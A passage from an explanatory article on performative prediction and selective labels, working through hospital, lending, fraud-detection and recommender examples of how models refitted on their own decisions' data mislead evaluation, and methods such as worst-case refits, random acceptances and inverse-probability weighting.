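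### Measuring again, or fixing the response

Liley and colleagues suggest several remedies that change what staff record or do. One is to measure the features again after doctors have acted. In their counterexample, the analyst's file would then list the two people's sums as −0.9 and 1.3 instead of 0.5 and −0.5. With these sums, the two people's altered risks lie exactly on the original curve, and the logistic regression can recover that curve.

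This requires the interventions to work through measured features. If doctors also arrange home visits and nobody records them, the new measurements will miss part of the change. It also requires a given feature value to carry the same risk however it came about. Liley and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic. For example, a patient whose blood pressure is normal because of medication may have a different risk from one who never needed any.

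A hospital could avoid the second measurement by fixing the doctors' response in advance. If a rule specifies exactly how far doctors should shift each feature at each score, the analyst can calculate the −0.9 from the original 0.5. Liley and colleagues would keep the score unchanged and update the rule every round. The analyst estimates how risk depends on the shifted features, then chooses the rule that prevents the most outcomes within the budget. The simple version assumes that unrecorded features don't matter, that risks change little between rounds, and that doctors follow the rule exactly. Liley and colleagues also warn that regulators may treat such a rule as a medical device.

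Successive adjuvancy, in which doctors act on the old score and then on the new one, avoids the mismatch between a model's training data and its use. But in a simplified case with one changeable feature and mild enough responses, Liley and colleagues show that repeating this moves everyone towards the same risk. Suppose that level is 20% and each step halves the distance to it. A person at 40% moves to 30%, 25% and 22.5%, which is the intended benefit. A person at 10% moves to 15%, 17.5% and 18.75%, because doctors keep shifting care away from people with low scores. With stronger responses, the scores can become chaotic. These results did not go through peer review and do not appear in the published paper.

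A more modest option is to show doctors the higher of the old and new scores. With Sharp and Refitted, this gives 40% and 10%, so doctors keep treating the high-risk group. But the combined score can never fall below the old one, even if the disease has become milder.

### Bounding the error

When none of these corrections is possible, an analyst may still be able to limit how misleading the latest records are. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) derives upper bounds on how far a refitted model's error on the records it learned from can differ from its error in the wider population. The bounds grow with the share of people in the records whose data changed in response to predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted while the rest of the population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the records the analyst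 can check.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with German employment records. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and effective training makes the prediction less likely to come true. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. Treating those changes as responses to a model, they calculate with 95% confidence that a refitted model's log loss in the population exceeds its log loss on the changed records by at most 0.3. That is a very large possible gap, since predicting 50% for everyone gives a log loss of 0.69. Sampling error contributes only about 0.01 of it. The other 0.29 comes from the 3% of people whose data changed, and collecting more records with the same share of changes would not reduce it.

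Rodemann and colleagues call this an illustration, not an application, because the records don't contain the predictions an application would need. In a second exercise, they simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers and assumed that it always worked. The guarantee weakened as more people received training. They advise keeping the model fitted before anyone responded to predictions, which has the tightest bound, and using later records only to estimate how strongly people respond. This advice would favour Sharp over Refitted, but the bounds don't cover the two-group example because they require outcomes to change gradually with the model.

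## When outcomes are known only for the cases the model selected

Labels (recorded outcomes) are selective when a decision prevents the outcome from being observed, as when a bank refuses a loan. A hospital that acts on a prediction, by contrast, still finds out what happened to the patient. A payment company doesn't learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, and a video site gets no clicks on a video it didn't show. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail decisions, which Lakkaraju and colleagues studied in 2017. A judge who jails a defendant until trial prevents anyone from seeing what the defendant would have done if released.

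*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that exist only if someone is accepted. A blocked payment either was or wasn't made with a stolen card, even if nobody finds out which, but an applicant who is refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it or default. The natural measure for a lender is therefore the chance that an applicant would default if granted the loan, across all applicants.

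### A reversal in which nobody's behaviour changes

Suppose the 1,000 people in the two-group example are applying for loans, the outcome is default, and the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. A refusal doesn't change how risky a person is. With Sharp, the bank lends only to the low-risk group, and 50 of those 500 people default. Sharp and Refitted both have a Brier score of 0.09 on these loans, because both predict 10% for the low-risk group. The bank can't tell from these scores which model is better, although with Refitted it would also lend to the high-risk group, 40% of whom would default.

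A small error in the better model can then reverse the ranking. If Sharp had predicted 40% and 12%, it would score 0.0904 on the accepted loans, slightly worse than Refitted. It would score 0.165 over all applicants, much better than Refitted's 0.196.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that refitting on accepted cases can take a model as far from the right one as its range allows. In their example every applicant would repay. A single feature X is 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%. The model predicts a repayment probability of

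1 / (1 + e^−θX),

where θ can lie anywhere from 0 to a cap, here set at 3. The bank lends if the prediction is at least 50%. At θ = 0 the model predicts 50% for everyone, so everyone gets a loan. At any higher θ the prediction for the larger group falls below 50%, and the bank refuses all of them.

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. Its average over everyone is 0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^−θ), which rises with θ. Among applicants with X = 1, it is log(1 + e^−θ), which falls as θ rises.

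| Model | Prediction for X = 1 | Prediction for X = −1 | Log loss where X = 1 | Log loss over everyone | Applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | None |
| θ = 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 2.75 | 90% |

A bank that starts with θ = 0.01 sees repayments only from applicants with X = 1. Its first refit raises θ to 3, and later refits leave it there. The bank turns away nine applicants in ten, all of whom would have repaid. Only a bank that starts at exactly 0 sees everyone's outcome and stays at 0, the stable model it would reach with complete records.

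The model in this example is unusually rigid because it can raise its prediction for one group only by lowering it for the other. A more flexible model wouldn't have to lower its prediction for the refused applicants, but the accepted loans would give it no evidence about those applicants.

### Planning for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose to keep the refused applicants in the calculation. The bank knows their features, and it may be able to say that their chance of repaying lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. Let Δ be a model's loss if the applicant repays minus its loss if the applicant defaults. The expected loss is then a straight line in the chance of repaying, so it is greatest at one of the two bounds. For refused applicants, the refit minimises a smooth version of that worst case:

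worst-case loss = loss if the applicant defaults + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)).

For accepted applicants it uses the ordinary loss.

In the example with θ, a bank that knows nothing about refused applicants has to use bounds of 0 and 1. Its refit still gives θ = 0.105 instead of 3, and a log loss over everyone of 0.74, close to the best possible 0.69. Cautious refitting can therefore remove most of a model's error without changing any decisions. Here the model still predicts 47% for the larger group, so the bank keeps refusing the same 90% of applicants. If the bank knew that at least 12% of them would repay, the refit would return to θ = 0 and everyone would get a loan.

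The method comes with a guarantee. After one refit, the distance between the cautious model and the model the bank would have fitted with every outcome is at most

(R / γ) × the average of (u − l), counting accepted applicants as zero.

This form applies to logistic regression. R is the largest size the features can have, and γ is again the strong convexity of the loss. κ is the largest such distance. If refitting with complete outcomes would shrink the distance to the stable model by a factor η each round, the cautious refits end up within κ / (1 − η) of that model. Valdrighi and colleagues don't prove that the refits settle, so the refits may keep moving within that distance. The bound can also be very loose. In the example, the bound is about 20, although θ can only range from 0 to 3 and the actual distance is 0.105.

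Narrow bounds require an assumption about how quickly the chance of repaying changes with applicants' features. Suppose it can't change by more than 15 percentage points per unit of distance between two applicants' features. If accepted applicants with certain features repay 60% of the time, a refused applicant one unit away must have between a 45% and 75% chance of repaying. Data from older rounds helps narrow the bounds, because earlier models may have accepted people whom the current one refuses. If the model changes people's chance of repaying, the bounds must be wider to allow for that.

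Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on a simulated lender that refitted its model 400 times, with 100,000 applicants per round. The applicants' credit scores came from American data and rose or fell in response to the model. When the limit on how fast risk changes was set correctly, the bounds for refused applicants soon narrowed to about 10 percentage points and eventually to 8. The final model was 0.212 away from the stable model that a lender would reach if it saw every applicant's outcome, closer than any rival method came. Refitting only on accepted applicants ended further away, and adding data from previous rounds made almost no difference. A doubly robust estimate diverged because a fixed threshold gives many kinds of applicant no chance of acceptance.

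The distance rose to 0.282 when the lender overstated the limit by half and fell to 0.159 when it understated the limit by half, although bounds that are too narrow can exclude the truth and void the guarantee. The log loss after deployment was 0.336 in all these cases, so the differences in distance hardly mattered in this simulation. They could matter a lot where risk jumps just past the threshold. In the two-group loan example, a bank that assumed risk changes slowly could estimate the refused group's risk at about 10% when it is 40%.

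The lender can't determine the right limit from accepted loans, because two risk curves may be identical for accepted applicants but differ for refused ones. It has to rely on expert judgement or accept some applicants at random. In the simulation, 2,000 random acceptances gave a limit of 0.287, almost twice the true 0.15. With that limit, the distance was 0.363 and the log loss rose by only 0.001.

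### Letting some refused cases through

A company willing to accept cases at random can also use those cases directly. Manapat's 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* described how the payments company Stripe came to do so. Stripe had trained a fraud model on payments from January to September 2013 and tested it on payments from October. The results looked good, and the company began blocking payments that scored above 50. A year later, it trained and tested a new model with the same features, method and amount of data. The new model looked much worse in testing and then did badly in use.

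The sharp drop came from training the new model on the payments left after the old one had blocked those it scored as most suspicious. A common explanation was that fraudsters had adapted. Manapat agrees that they do, but not enough to explain a drop that sharp.

Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. In training and testing, each released payment gets an inverse-probability weight of 20, and every other allowed payment gets a weight of 1. Stripe sets the probabilities, so it doesn't have to estimate them. The released payments work like a holdout group, but the group only needs payments that Stripe would have blocked, because it already sees the outcomes of all the others.

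Manapat gives an example with invented numbers. Of a million payments, 900,000 score below 50, and 10,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50. The company lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent. With the weights, the high-scoring payments include an estimated 80,000 frauds, so the model catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Without the weights, it would appear to catch 4,000 of 14,000, or 29%.

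To get this estimate, the company lets through 4,000 frauds that the model would have stopped. It could release far fewer payments if it only wanted to estimate the model's catch rate. With 50 high-scoring payments, about 40 of them fraudulent, the estimate would usually fall between 87% and 90%. Training a new model, or telling which of two good models is better, requires releasing many more.

Stripe later varied the chance of release with the score. It released a larger share of payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 10,000 at a score of 100. Manapat gives the hypothetical example of a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for fraud losses it deliberately allows. Stripe can use the same log to test any number of new models and thresholds, whereas a live A/B test compares only the versions that are running.

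A payment with a one-in-10,000 chance of release carries a weight of 10,000, so Stripe's 90-day performance figures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. Payments are also not independent, because a fraudster whose card is declined will often try again. Manapat therefore advises releasing or blocking a whole checkout session together.

### Evidence from a lender

Few lenders will grant loans at random, but Monedo did so for some of its small loans in Spain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the company, where several of the researchers had worked. Monedo had used a score to accept 39,579 applications and refuse 18,047, and had granted another 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. Of the borrowers selected by score, 39% fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of the unscored borrowers.

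The paper assumes a $375 loan, 17% interest and a lender that loses half of what a defaulter owes, which comes to about $220 per bad loan. The random sample contained about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary loans, so under these assumptions it cost the lender roughly $117,000 more. About 1,300 borrowers also ended up with a debt they couldn't keep up with.

In return, Monedo could properly test its evaluation methods. Kozodoi and colleagues used each method to estimate how well a model would perform, then compared the estimate with the model's performance on the random sample. The table gives the typical size of the error. The bad rate is for the 20% to 40% of applicants whom the model rates safest.

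| Estimated quantity | Accepted loans only | Accepted loans, reweighted | Doubly robust | Refusals given simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.123 | 0.128 | – | 0.011 |
| Brier score | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.007 |
| Bad rate | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.117 | 0.013 |

Reweighting hardly helped, because some kinds of applicant never got a loan. The doubly robust method did worse than no correction, partly because Kozodoi and colleagues had to adapt it to data with no outcomes for refused applicants.

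They developed the method in the last column, which they call Bayesian evaluation. It takes each refused applicant's risk from an older model and draws an outcome at random with that probability. It then scores the new model on accepted and refused applicants together, repeats the draw many times and averages the results. In their simulations, testing on accepted applicants gave an estimated bad rate of about 1% when the true rate was 21%. Bayesian evaluation roughly halved the error. Even when they severely corrupted the older model's risk estimates, it was still better than ignoring refused applicants.

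That result depends on the older model being at least roughly right about the people it refused, which it isn't in the example by Valdrighi and colleagues. If the bank drew the refused applicants' outcomes from the model with θ = 3, it would assume that only 5% of them would repay. That model would get a log loss of 0.18 and the better one 0.69, so Bayesian evaluation would still rank the better model lower.

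Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that a lender choosing its acceptance rate by Bayesian evaluation could earn up to 5.7 cents more per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. (They also give $29 for such a loan, which exceeds their maximum.) If Monedo's random sample had led to an equally good choice, it would have paid for itself after about 5,500 loans.

Testing on accepted loans can also fail at the simpler task of ranking models. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, trained credit models with many different settings and ranked them by AUC, once on accepted loans and once on a sample that included people the lender would normally refuse. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, so choosing a model by its AUC on accepted loans was about as good as choosing at random. All the models used the same basic method,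 and their true differences may have been small, which would make any ranking less reliable.

In medicine, random acceptance is often not an option. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It scores a model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain, and uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to the others. These guesses are weaker evidence than a random sample, because the experts may well share the assumptions behind the treatment decisions.

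### Counting refusals as bad outcomes

Some organisations record refused cases as failures instead of leaving them out. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes this as common practice in fraud detection, where a blocked application goes into the next training set as a confirmed fraud.

The effect is large when fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model flags 50 of them along with 5% of the honest ones, which is 495. The next training set contains 595 applications labeled as fraud, including the 50 frauds the model missed. Of those 595, 83% are honest. The bank can't see the problem in its own figures because it counts every false alarm as a caught fraud.

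Pombal and colleagues simulated this practice on more than 500,000 applications to open an account at a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. In each of four rounds, they set the threshold so that the model appeared to flag 5% of honest applicants. Among older applicants, it actually flagged 8% of the honest ones in the first round and 30% in the last. The gap between age groups still tended to widen when each group had its own threshold, meant to equalise false alarms. Discarding older data brought the apparent and real rates closer together but widened the gap between groups.

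The Monedo data support the same conclusion. When Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model with every refused applicant labelled as bad, its AUC on the random sample was 0.67. A model trained without the refused applicants had an AUC of 0.80.

### Items that nobody was shown

A recommender system shows some items far more often than others, though it seldom excludes any entirely. People can rate or click on only what they come across, so testing a new model on these records favours one that promotes the same items as the old model.

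Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, checked this with two datasets that include ratings of randomly chosen items. One came from Yahoo!'s music service, where 5,400 users each rated ten random songs, and the other, called Coat, from a simulated clothes shop. They scored models by nDCG, which is higher when the items a user likes are nearer the top of the model's list. For one pair of models on the Yahoo! data, the results were:

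| Ratings used for scoring | Model BPR | Model MF |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 0.270 | 0.266 |
| The 5 most exposed songs | 0.622 | 0.330 |
| The other 995 songs | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| Randomly chosen songs | 0.169 | 0.172 |

BPR wins on the ordinary test set because it does very well on five songs, which account for 8% of the ratings. MF is better on the rest and on the random songs, though only slightly. Jadidinejad and colleagues found a similar pattern in film ratings from MovieLens, where four films determined which of two models came first. They argue that the model that does better on the other 99% of ratings should come first in any reasonable evaluation, but a large deficit on a few popular films could outweigh a small lead elsewhere. Without random ratings for MovieLens, the result shows only how easily a few films can change the ranking.

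The comparison of all 104 models they tested is more informative. The next table gives, for each way of scoring, roughly what share of model pairs ranked in the same order as on the random items. Guessing would get 50%.

| Scoring method | Yahoo! | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 81% | 60% |
| Each rating weighted by the inverse of its estimated exposure | 82% | 61% |
| More and less exposed items scored separately, then averaged | 86% | 64% |
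| Most exposed items left out | 86% | 75% |

So an ordinary test set misorders about one pair in five on the Yahoo! data and two in five on the much smaller Coat data. Weighting barely improves on this. Stripe uses the same formula, but it knows each payment's chance of release because it chose that chance. Jadidinejad and colleagues had to estimate an item's exposure from how many ratings it had received and assume that exposure was the same for every user. A site that adds some randomness to what it shows and records each item's chance of appearing would have the correct weights.
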